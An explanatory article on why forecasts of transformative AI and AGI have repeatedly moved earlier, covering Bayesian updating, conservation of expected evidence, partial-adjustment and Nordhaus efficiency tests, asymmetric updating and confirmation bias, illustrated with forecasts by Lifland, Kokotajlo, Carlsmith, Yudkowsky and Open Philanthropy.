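# Biased updating in forecasts of transformative AI, and the mathematics of repeated revisions

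## What a timelines forecast says and what Bayesian updating requires

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but researchers, forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of the date. A timelines forecast is a probability distribution over the arrival date, although its author often reports only the median. Many forecasts use a related milestone instead, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Forecasters revise their estimates as evidence comes in, and many of these revisions have been towards earlier dates. People who follow the subject disagree about what to conclude from that.

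Eli Lifland forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians for AGI. His median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 by July 2022 and 2038 by January 2024, and over the next fifteen months it moved to 2035, 2032 and then 2031. All five revisions were towards earlier dates, though he then moved back to 2035 during 2025. Someone who looked at these medians in April 2025 might well have thought that Lifland kept underestimating AI and should have jumped to the early 2030s at once.

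People draw the same inference about whole groups of forecasters. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now expected an "intelligence explosion", a phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027 after all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a major update on the report was probably wise but indicated an earlier mistake. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the influential forecasts already go far beyond what AI companies' own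 data on real work support. Whether a run of revisions is evidence for either view depends on what the forecasts measure and on what probability theory requires of a forecaster.

### Three numbers for one forecast

A forecaster can summarize a distribution over arrival dates in several ways. One is the probability of arrival by a fixed year. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% probability by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Another summary is the median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%. A third is the mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by probability.

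The median and mean can differ greatly because transformative AI could arrive centuries from now but not before today, which gives arrival dates a long right tail. Lifland's 2021 forecast gave transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The median is about 2060 however the last third is spread over the years after 2100, but the mean depends heavily on that spread. If the probability is spread evenly within each earlier interval, the mean is about 2102 when the last third averages 2200, and about 2135 when it averages 2300. If there is some chance that transformative AI never arrives, the mean is not finite, but the median still is as long as the probability of eventual arrival is more than half. This is presumably one reason people seldom publish means.

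A small change in probability can move a median by many years. In 2018 Kokotajlo put 30% on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which Lifland's list converts, with a "maybe", into a median of 2070. In 2020 he put 40% on the same date, which the list converts into a median of 2050. A rise of ten percentage points therefore moved the listed median twenty years earlier. For small changes, the median moves by about the change in probability divided by the probability per year near the median. A shift of five points moves the median by ten years if the forecaster assigns half a percentage point to each year, but by only one year if the forecaster assigns five points to each. Lifland's first two revisions, of ten and twelve years, therefore need not reflect stronger evidence than his later revisions of three years and one year.

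The skew also affects confidence. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, evidence for later arrival may leave a forecaster less certain, because it spreads the probability over more years of the tail.

Newspapers have added to the confusion by mixing medians with the mode, the single most likely date. *AI 2027* took its title from a modal year, and Lifland complains that the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post compared that old mode with a newer forecast based on medians. The mode of a right-skewed distribution usually falls before its median, so this comparison alone can make a forecast seem to have moved later.

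### What counts as a revision

A revision is the difference between a new forecast and the previous one for the same event, but the event being forecast tends to change. Lifland's median of 2060 comes first in a list of AGI medians, though it was a forecast of transformative AI. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that their future forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government slowdown. Their earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had in practice been assuming none. The difference between a forecast made before the announcement and one made after it therefore partly reflects a change in the question.

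"Timelines are getting shorter" can mean that a forecaster has moved the predicted date earlier or that fewer years remain until that date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI stood at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time remaining until mid-2027 fell from about four and a half years to about two and a half. By April 2025 his median had moved later, to 2028, but that was still fewer years away than 2027 had been in December 2022. From here on, downward drift means a run of revisions to earlier calendar dates, not a shrinking number of years remaining.

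The passage of time alone should push the forecast date slightly later. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster spreads their probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the ten years to the end of 2036. The median is the start of 2032, five years away. After a year, AGI has not arrived and nothing else notable has happened. The remaining probability is spread evenly over nine years, so the median is now the middle of 2032, half a year later than before and four and a half years away. A forecaster whose median date stays the same has therefore seen, or thinks they have seen, some evidence for faster progress.

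### Bayes' rule and the balance of expected evidence

Bayes' rule determines how far such evidence should move a belief. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A company is about to test a new model. The forecaster thinks the model has a 60% chance of passing if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 20% chance if it is not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of one half (40% divided by 80%), which lowers the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

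Before the test, the overall chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. The forecaster should therefore expect a 28% chance that the forecast will rise to 43% and a 72% chance that it will fall to 11%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%, the same as the forecaster's starting estimate.

This is no accident of the numbers. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation. H can be true together with E or without it, so the law of total probability gives

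P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, each weighted by today's chance of coming to hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule the name in his title. Probability theorists know it as a case of the law of iterated expectations. Subtracting P(H) from both sides gives the version that matters most for revisions:

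0 = [P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H | not E) − P(H)] × P(not E)

Before seeing new evidence, a Bayesian forecaster's expected change in probability is zero. If seeing a piece of evidence would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower the probability, and the less likely outcome must cause the larger change. Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of a woman's guilt, because witches were thought to feign virtue. A forecaster who moves their AGI date earlier after every impressive model but never later after a disappointing one makes the same mistake.

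When the updates come one after another, the rule makes the forecaster's probability a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. If p(t) is the probability at time t, then

E[ p(t+1) | everything known at t ] = p(t)

and the same holds for any later date, right up to the day when the question resolves and the probability goes to 0 or 1. Two qualifications are easy to miss. The rule governs the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, and does not carry over to the median date, which can have a predictable drift even when every probability behaves. And the expectation is the forecaster's own. An onlooker with better information may be able to predict perfectly well which way the forecaster will move next, without the forecaster having broken any rule of coherence.

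Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, gives an example of breaking this rule in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. It concerns p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone thinks GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model, is 80% likely to be "scary smart". They will put p(doom) at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their p(doom) now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far off and does not feel real, so they guess that they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary smart model, and report 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they predicted, they jump to 50%.

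This mistake can cost them money. While they still expect to be at 20%, they will gladly agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. When GPT-6 does turn out scary, they value the ticket at $50 but must sell it for $30. Their error was in the 18%, which left out a reaction they could have foreseen.

### Reflection, and when to trust one's later self

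In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes a closely related rule, which he calls the General Reflection Principle. Under this principle, a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions that, as far as they can now tell, they may come to hold later. He gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although his own manual guarantees that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast violates the principle. The principle is weaker than conservation of expected evidence, since it requires only that today's probability lie somewhere in the range, not at the weighted average, but it also covers people whose probabilities are vague.

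Van Fraassen first defended reflection with the kind of betting argument that Carlsmith applies to his ticket seller. Green and Hitchcock (1994) recount in *Reflections on reflection* that critics found the consequences hard to accept. The objection that van Fraassen's title refers to is that Ulysses knows he will think differently once he hears the sirens, but this gives him no reason to think differently now. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but who should not raise their estimate in advance. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, accordingly treats reflection as a principle about learning, or more generally about changes of opinion for the better.

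This restriction matters for published forecasts because not every revision reflects something learned about AI. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from their good arguments, or their company may have swayed him without giving him evidence. We can't tell which from the two medians, 2038 and 2035.

### A predictable direction is allowed

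Carlsmith shows that the direction of a change in confidence can be predictable even when the expected change is zero. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They should expect a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by ninety-nine. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so they should not raise their confidence before opening the newspaper.

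The same arithmetic can produce long runs. Suppose that each time a forecaster revises the probability of AGI by 2040, there is a 90% chance that it rises by one point and a 10% chance that it falls by nine. The expected change is zero every time, but the chance of five rises in a row is about 59%. If rises and falls were equally likely, it would be about 3%. So a reader who treats the directions of Lifland's five revisions as coin flips could misjudge the chance of such a run by a factor of nearly twenty. The reader also needs to know how large a move in the opposite direction he was risking each time, which a list of medians does not include.

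Mowshowitz's inference from the METR report needs a further premise for a similar reason. A forecaster who gave METR's finding a 5% chance, and then revised a long way on seeing it, has done what the rule requires. Mowshowitz's further premise is that the finding was foreseeable, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own pace, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for a new model had already put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. If so, the 5% was a mistake, but the evidence for that is the information already public, not the size of the revision. He also reports, however, that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests either that the finding was harder to foresee than he thinks or that many well-informed people made the same mistake.

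People disagree about why forecasts have drifted downward. The first view is that forecasters react too little to new evidence, so each revision accounts for only part of it and leaves some for the next. Benjamin Todd (2026) supports this view in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, where he finds that most forecasters, himself included, expected slower progress over the last eighteen months than actually occurred. The second view is that pessimism about AI risk makes forecasts too early, because worried people give evidence for early arrival more weight than equally strong evidence against it. The third is that a rational forecaster can revise in the same direction many times in a row, so downward drift alone does not show either kind of mistake.

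## The case that steady shortening shows forecasters react too little

A forecaster who has moved their AGI date earlier five times may suspect that a sixth move is coming. Some people advise making it now. Carlsmith cites a tweet in which the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy puts this advice as "just update all the way, bro". Some defend it by saying that a good Bayesian can never predict the direction of their next revision, but the example of the election and the newspaper showed that they sometimes can. Carlsmith notes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that some of Yudkowsky's public comments suggest the mistaken view, though Yudkowsky's essay on expected evidence does not.

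A better defence rests on conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster who puts 30% on AGI by 2035, but expects on average to put 45% on it in two years, even after allowing for a possible slump in AI, should say 45% today. If they wait for the next few models to confirm what they already expect, their published forecast will be worse in the meantime.

### Closing part of the gap

Partial adjustment is a simple model of a forecaster who makes this mistake. At each revision the forecaster closes only a fraction k of the gap between the published forecast and the one that the evidence justifies:

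new forecast = old forecast + k × (justified forecast − old forecast)

The forecaster updates fully if k = 1 and not at all if k = 0. Suppose k = 0.3, and the justified date for AGI jumps from 2050 to 2030 and then stays there. The first revision covers 30% of the twenty-year gap, which gives 2044. The second covers 30% of the remaining fourteen years, which gives 2040. The next three dates are 2037, 2035 and 2033. One piece of news has produced five revisions in the same direction, and the published date is still more than three years too late.

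The gap at any revision has two parts. One is the share of the previous gap that the forecaster left open, and the other is any movement in the justified forecast since then. The forecaster closes a fraction k of both, so

revision = (1 − k) × previous revision + k × new information

where "new information" means the change in the justified forecast. If news arrives at random and is as likely to point one way as the other, successive revisions have a correlation of 1 − k, here 0.7.

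Someone who knows k can calculate the date that the forecasts are approaching. Without further news, each revision is 0.7 times the one before, so all the revisions still to come add up to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the latest one. The second revision was 4.2 years, so the remaining revisions total 9.8 years and move the forecast from 2039.8 to 2030. The "update all the way" argument is strongest here, because the calculation shows how far the forecast should move as well as in which direction.

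The model is easiest to follow with forecast dates, but a rational forecaster's median date can drift predictably. A test for under-reaction is therefore more reliable if it uses the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035.

### What economists found in their own forecasts

*Forecasting Efficiency*, by the economist William Nordhaus (1987), proposed a test based on this correlation. Nordhaus called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when it is made. His test applies a weaker standard, which requires only that forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts. If they do, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones, since otherwise they could have predicted part of it from those revisions. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation.

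Most earlier studies had compared forecasts of different events, such as growth in one year and growth in the next. Nordhaus (1985, working-paper version) argued that following the revisions of a forecast for a single event can give a more powerful test. This approach is also practical for AI timelines because researchers can use it before the event happens.

Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions, made between 1978 and 1982, to the consensus forecast and those of four major forecasters. They found that forecasters processed new information slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes, and saw possible signs of forecasters moving towards the consensus. *Economic Forecasts*, an article in World Economics, reports that revisions to growth forecasts for fourteen major economies from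 1990 onwards were extremely smooth, so forecasters did not predict a recession until fairly late in the year it happened.

These results make it reasonable to suspect under-reaction in forecasts of AI, but they don't prove it. Economic forecasters soon learn whether they were right about next year's growth, but nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Revisions also aren't always positively correlated. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) discusses cases where the test fails because each revision tends to reverse the previous one.

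Applying the test to AI timelines is also difficult because the series are short. Lifland's five revisions to 2031 give only four consecutive pairs, too few to tell a correlation of 0.7 from none. Clements shows that pooling forecasts of several events can help when there are few forecasts of each. Pooling several AI forecasters would help much less, because they react to the same model releases and read each other's work, so their revisions are not independent observations.

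### Predicting something without feeling it

According to Carlsmith, forecasters adjust only part of the way because people can predict a development and still fail to react to it until they see it. For this reason, the person in his GPT-6 example reported an 18% chance of doom, although their own later reactions implied 42%.

He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report on AI risk, he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would by then have built the advanced, agentic AI systems such a catastrophe requires. Together these imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once the systems exist. He soon realized that he did not expect to feel 92% safe facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate.

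By his own numbers, Carlsmith should have thought a rise from 5% to at least 10% less likely than not. If he had given a 60% chance to later holding at least 10%, his average future estimate would have been at least 6%, more than the 5% he reported. He allows that he may have seen worrying evidence in between, but thinks he may also have been wrong.

His 5% was an estimate of risk, but the same failure could make a timelines forecast too late. Suppose someone is 90% sure that next year's model will be able to write a working program from a short description, and puts 25% on AGI by 2035. When the model does this, they jump to 40%. If 40% is the right response, they should have been at 36% or more beforehand (0.9 × 40%, plus something for the case where the model fails). They have treated a result they expected as a surprise. If they do this with every model, they will revise in the same direction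 each time, even if AI progress follows the trend they predicted.

Carlsmith describes something like this in his reaction to language models. He expected them to improve quickly and had no particular reason to think progress would stall, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. He says his gut expectations failed to reflect information he already had.

The later reaction may not always be the right one, and Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for biases such as a phobia of flying. He also thinks that if he finds advanced AI less frightening up close, his earlier fear should give way. And he points out that people sometimes react surprisingly little when a feared capability arrives, partly because they get used to things quickly. So this mechanism can explain why a forecast lags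 behind the evidence, but vivid experience may not correct the forecast by the right amount.

### Noticing old evidence late

A forecaster may also miss evidence that has been public for years. Carlsmith says researchers had described scaling laws by 2017, or at least by 2020. These laws describe how AI performance improves regularly as models use more computing power and data. ChatGPT brought language models to wide attention only at the end of 2022. Someone who first looked into AI then might have made a large revision in 2023 because of evidence that was several years old.

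Late attention also makes the average forecast of a group hard to interpret. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 2050, and the evidence justifies 2030. Each quarter, 30% of those who have not yet looked at the evidence do so and move straight to 2030. The group's average then runs 2044, 2040, 2037, exactly as in the model of partial adjustment, although nobody reacts too little to the evidence they read (each person has k = 1 from the moment they look). The average is still too late, and a reader who knew about the delay could improve on it, but anyone who has already moved would make their forecast worse by moving further.

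### Pressure to sound moderate

Yudkowsky thinks social pressure has also kept forecasts too late. His main example is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, published a report that estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and biological evolution. Her median forecast for its arrival was about 2050. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the method and complained that forecasters were still settling on "thirty years" because it sounded reasonable, a habit he calls Platt's law and traces to the 1980s.

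Platt's law cannot explain downward drift by itself. A forecaster who always says transformative AI is thirty years away will predict 2050 in 2020 and 2055 in 2025, so their date moves later. Social pressure produces downward drift only if the range of respectable answers shifts towards earlier dates and forecasters follow it. Both could have happened after ChatGPT was released.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made the charge against Open Philanthropy more specific and invited people to refute it. He argued that until ChatGPT, its funding and publicity were based on a median forecast more than thirty years away and a risk of ruin below 10%. His leading examples were Cotra's report and Carlsmith's 5% estimate. In the discussion, he added that researchers know where their money comes from, and that funders select people whose views suit them.

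Commenters accepted part of this. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized the funder's position around 2020. But he also recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee would not give him an opinion on something, because the staff did not want grantees to tailor their views to the funder's. Another commenter argued that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios in which transformative AI arrived sooner and was riskier, where staff thought they could make more difference. He cited a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the organization, that a probability above 10% of transformative AI within twenty years was important to its priorities.

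The timing of Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also counts against the view that the organization held back forecasts of faster progress until they became respectable. The report, which pointed to shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it says the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that the organization was willing to investigate faster progress, though it doesn't show how much the work influenced its leaders.

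A reply evidently by Karnofsky gives his probabilities for transformative AI as of November 2021. They almost exactly match Lifland's forecast from the same year, including the median of 2060. Lifland may have reached the numbers independently, but the match is what one would expect if forecasters were moving towards a shared view, as Nordhaus and Durlauf suspected economists were. Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI has a more than 50% chance of arriving by about 2031. He concedes that his earlier forecast may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but says that very few people, including Kokotajlo, made comparably specific forecasts that look better now.

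One commenter's recollection in the thread supports the idea that published forecasts lagged behind private ones. The commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 where two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want this known. They feared that other actors would conclude that AI was important to get into and overlook the danger. If the memory is accurate, the public and private views differed for a strategic reason, not because the two wanted to sound moderate.

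Yudkowsky has a harder time explaining the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He suggested that groups advertising them produced very conservative AI forecasts partly because the groups sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. A commenter replied that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Cotra's report had already projected $1 billion for 2025. If they had been trying to please the funder, the commenter argued, they should have forecast faster progress. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might secretly want disagreement in the conservative direction, and the commenter said one could just as easily invent a reason for it to want the opposite. A theory of social pressure that fits both agreement and disagreement gets little support from either. Yudkowsky accepted that the superforecasters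 may have been honest and wrong.

### Whether to shift earlier still

Even if forecasts have tended to give dates that are too late, not everyone should necessarily shift theirs earlier now. AGI has not arrived, so the evidence that a 2050 median was too late consists largely of more recent forecasts, which could also be wrong. One commenter in the Open Philanthropy thread still gives a median of about 2045 for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. Many forecasters underestimated progress on shorter-term questions that have since resolved, but a person can underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and also overestimate how much passing them matters for AGI.

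Forecasts can also be too early. Yudkowsky recalls that as a teenager he wore a T-shirt announcing the "Singularity" for 2005. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more broadly that his older confident beliefs about technology turned out to be wrong. A commenter in the 2025 thread compared Cotra's forecast with two half-joking statements by Yudkowsky, which together suggest a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI that kills everyone. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's if AI capable of this arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter put the chance of arrival by 2037 at about 55%, which only slightly favors Yudkowsky.

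Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly been saying "I don't know". He had faced a similar problem in 2021, when he imagined Open Philanthropy asking how its estimate could be both worthless and predictably too late. He granted that the objection was partly fair, but distinguished his claim that the biological estimate provides very little information about arrival dates from his own view of AI, which happens to imply earlier dates. That view needs its own evidence, since flaws in an argument for 2050 don't support a date of 2030.

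To extrapolate from their own revisions, forecasters must also know that those revisions came from slow adjustment and not from fresh news. The sequence 2050, 2044, 2040, 2037 could come from someone with k = 0.3 who received one large surprise, or from someone with k = 1 who received three smaller ones. The first person should go straight to 2030, and the second should stay at 2037. Since the dates are the same in both cases, it helps to ask whether the evidence behind each revision was already public at the time of the previous one.

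The forecaster also needs a stable k, and small errors in it can change the forecast a great deal. In January 2024 Lifland's most recent revision was twelve years, from 2050 to 2038. Using the formula with k = 0.3, he would have expected another 28 years of revisions, to 2010. He moved seven years further, to 2031, and then back to 2035. With k = 0.8, the formula would have given 2035, but he could not have known that in advance.

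Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, which changes k. A commenter in the Open Philanthropy thread, who had commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks, reported that progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The better forecasters, according to the commenter, adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. If they had kept correcting for their earlier slowness, they would have overshot. Forecasters risk counting the same evidence twice if they give a new result its full weight and then shift again because their past shifts were too small.

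Sometimes moving all the way is clearly right. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of a forecast that depends on a specific obstacle. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70% likely that AI systems cannot learn on the job without a major breakthrough. They put 5% on AGI by 2035 if that is true and 50% if it is false, which gives 18.5% overall. If a system then clearly learns on the job without such a breakthrough, the forecaster should go to 50% at once. Stopping at 30% to avoid an embarrassing jump would repeat the pattern that Nordhaus and Durlauf saw in economists. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and not letting a wish for consistency lower the new estimate. But the article warns that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone else should make such a jump, because people seldom publish the full model behind their forecast.

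## The case that pessimism about AI risk pulls forecasts too early

A forecaster who misreads the evidence can also revise repeatedly in the same direction. Some critics suspect that people who fear AI do this. If so, forecasters who extrapolate from their own past revisions will make the error worse.

People who expect AGI soon often have a high p(doom) as well, and critics can cite this as evidence that pessimism biases forecasts. But the two would go together even if nobody were biased, because early dates are a good reason to worry.

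### Less time to prepare

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a simple model in which either AI causes a catastrophe or someone first solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone solves it. If AGI is thirty years away, the chance that alignment is still unsolved when it arrives is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. If AGI is ten years away, the chance is about 60%. A forecaster who moves their AGI date from thirty years away to ten should therefore become much more worried, even if they have learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

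The belief that AGI would be catastrophic is usually no reason to expect it sooner. Fear might delay AGI, if it leads governments to slow development. Some beliefs do bear on both the danger of AGI and its timing. For example, someone who thinks AI companies are racing each other will expect them to build AGI sooner and with less care. The alleged bias is only that fear changes how much weight a person gives to evidence about when AGI will arrive.

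A person's forecast can also move earlier while their p(doom) falls. A commenter on the same article moved their median from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, partly because of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Minerva, a language model that turned out to be good at mathematics. Their p(doom) fell slightly over the same period because other people had finally started to worry.

### Giving contrary evidence half its weight

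Asymmetric updating means giving evidence for one conclusion more weight than equally strong evidence against it. Its effect is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add on this scale.

Suppose that "AI soon" is false. A reader follows a stream of signals, such as test results and product releases, and each signal points to the right answer 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.405. Each signal for "AI soon" should add 0.405 to the reader's log-odds, and each signal against it should subtract 0.405. A biased reader gives the contrary signals only a fraction w of their proper weight. Since 40% of the signals point to "AI soon" and 60% point against it, the reader's log-odds change on average by

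0.405 × (0.4 − 0.6w) per signal

An unbiased reader (w = 1) loses an average of about 0.08 in log-odds per signal, while a reader who halves the weight of contrary signals (w = 0.5) gains about 0.04. If both start at 20%, or log-odds of −1.39, the biased reader's average log-odds after 100 signals are 2.67, a probability of about 93.5%. The unbiased reader's are −9.5, or about 1 chance in 13,000.

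The biased reader's final forecast still depends a good deal on luck. On average, 40 of the 100 signals point to "AI soon". If only 35 do, the forecast ends at 41%, and if 45 do, it ends at 99.7%.

The average change is zero when 0.4 = 0.6w, so the break-even weight is two thirds. Below this weight, more evidence takes the reader further from the truth, while above it the reader eventually reaches the truth, but slowly. With w = 0.8, they need two and a half times as many signals as an unbiased reader. The break-even weight falls as the evidence improves. If signals are right 90% of the time, it is one ninth, so only an extreme bias could move the reader away from the truth. A mild bias does the most harm when evidence is weak and ambiguous, as much of the public evidence about AGI is.

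Asymmetric updating violates conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a biased reader's forecast is 20%. A signal for "AI soon" raises it to 27%. A contrary signal should lower it to 14%, but they lower it only to 17%. They assign a 44% chance to the next signal pointing to "AI soon", so they should expect their forecast to be 21.5% on average after seeing it, above their current 20%. In principle, they could therefore detect the bias themselves.

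An outsider who sees only the published forecasts will find the bias much harder to detect. Suppose the biased reader publishes a new forecast after every 20 signals. Each time there is a 75% chance that their probability of "AI soon" has risen, so the chance of five rises in a row is about 24%. An unbiased reader in a world where AI really is coming soon has about a 25% chance of publishing five rises in a row. An outsider therefore can't tell the two readers apart from a run like Lifland's five revisions. Checking how a forecaster responded to particular disappointing results would help more.

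A correct forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was unbiased, either. If "AI soon" is true, the biased reader gains 0.16 per signal on average, and the unbiased reader gains 0.08. The biased reader will reach the right answer first and may look like the better forecaster.

### Confirmation bias protects late forecasts too

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a related bias that favors whatever a person already believes. The person starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives signals that are each right with probability θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favor, they misread it as support with probability q. They don't know they do this, and otherwise they follow Bayes' rule. If q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), they may become more and more certain of the false hypothesis and never recover, however much evidence they see.

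With signals that are right 60% of the time, the threshold for q is one sixth, which matches the break-even weight of two thirds. If a person misreads one in six contrary signals, then out of every six, five count against their view and one counts for it, so contrary signals have on average (5 − 1)/6, or two thirds, of their proper weight. Likewise, misreading one in four halves their weight.

Given enough signals, however, the reader who always favors "AI soon" will become certain of it even though it is false. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person who misreads one contrary signal in four becomes certain of the false hypothesis only 18% of the time, or 34% if they misread half. The person's starting point matters too. Someone who begins at about 23% on "AI soon" will at first misread some of the evidence for it as evidence against it. If they misread one contrary signal in four, the model's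 formulas give only about a 1.4% chance that they ever become certain of "AI soon" when it is false.

Confirmation bias is therefore a poor explanation for why some forecasters moved from late dates to early ones. While they expected AGI in 2060, it would have made them discount signs of faster progress. Rabin and Schrag show that someone who has recently changed sides is likely to be underconfident in their new view, because they spent so long misreading the evidence for it. This suggests that recent converts to early dates may not have moved far enough. Confirmation bias better explains the forecasts of people who have always expected AGI soon. A person who starts 60% confident of a false hypothesis has a 32% chance of becoming certain of it if they misread one contrary signal in four, and a 72% chance if they misread half.

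Experimental evidence suggests that people treat arguments about dangerous technology this way. Rabin and Schrag report that the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same material on the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. Among the supporters, 54% became more favorable to nuclear technology and 7% became less favorable. Among the opponents, 45% became more hostile and 7% became less hostile. If AI forecasters behave similarly, bias will strengthen the views of both those who are worried about AI and those who are not.

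But this result could also arise because, as Rabin and Schrag acknowledge, some people may always lean one way when evidence is ambiguous, whatever they currently believe. That is closer to what the critics allege about pessimists. An experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross avoids this problem because the researchers created the beliefs themselves. They showed students a video of a nine-year-old girl in either a rich or a poor neighborhood, then asked them to estimate her reading level. The two groups' estimates differed by about 0.4 of a school grade. Other students, split in the same way, also watched a second video, identical for both groups, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Their estimates differed by almost a whole grade.

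Later work on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues also supports models in which people interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe. Rabin and Schrag think the bias arises only when evidence is open to interpretation. For example, a teacher can misjudge a vague answer more easily than a multiple-choice test. A forecaster likewise has more freedom in interpreting a product demonstration than a test score, though deciding what the score means for AGI also takes judgment.

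### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also overshoot without any wish to confirm a belief. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines a listener who can't assess the technical evidence and hears a series of people announce that they now believe something. It is reasonable for the listener to update a little with each announcement, but if those people all read the same evidence, the listener may update too far in total. The listener should then undo some of the updates rather than jump to where the trend seems to lead.

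Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI by 2035, and someone publishes a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The report should raise the forecast to 43%. But before reading it, the forecaster hears five colleagues announce one after another that it has changed their minds, and treats each announcement as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, which raises the forecast to 65%. If the forecaster then reads the report and counts it again, the forecast reaches 85%.

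The social pressure that Yudkowsky blames for late dates could make dates too early in a community that expects AGI soon. This doesn't require pessimism, but it could affect worried people more if they mostly listen to each other. It is hard to see from outside, because the forecaster can give a good reason for each revision.

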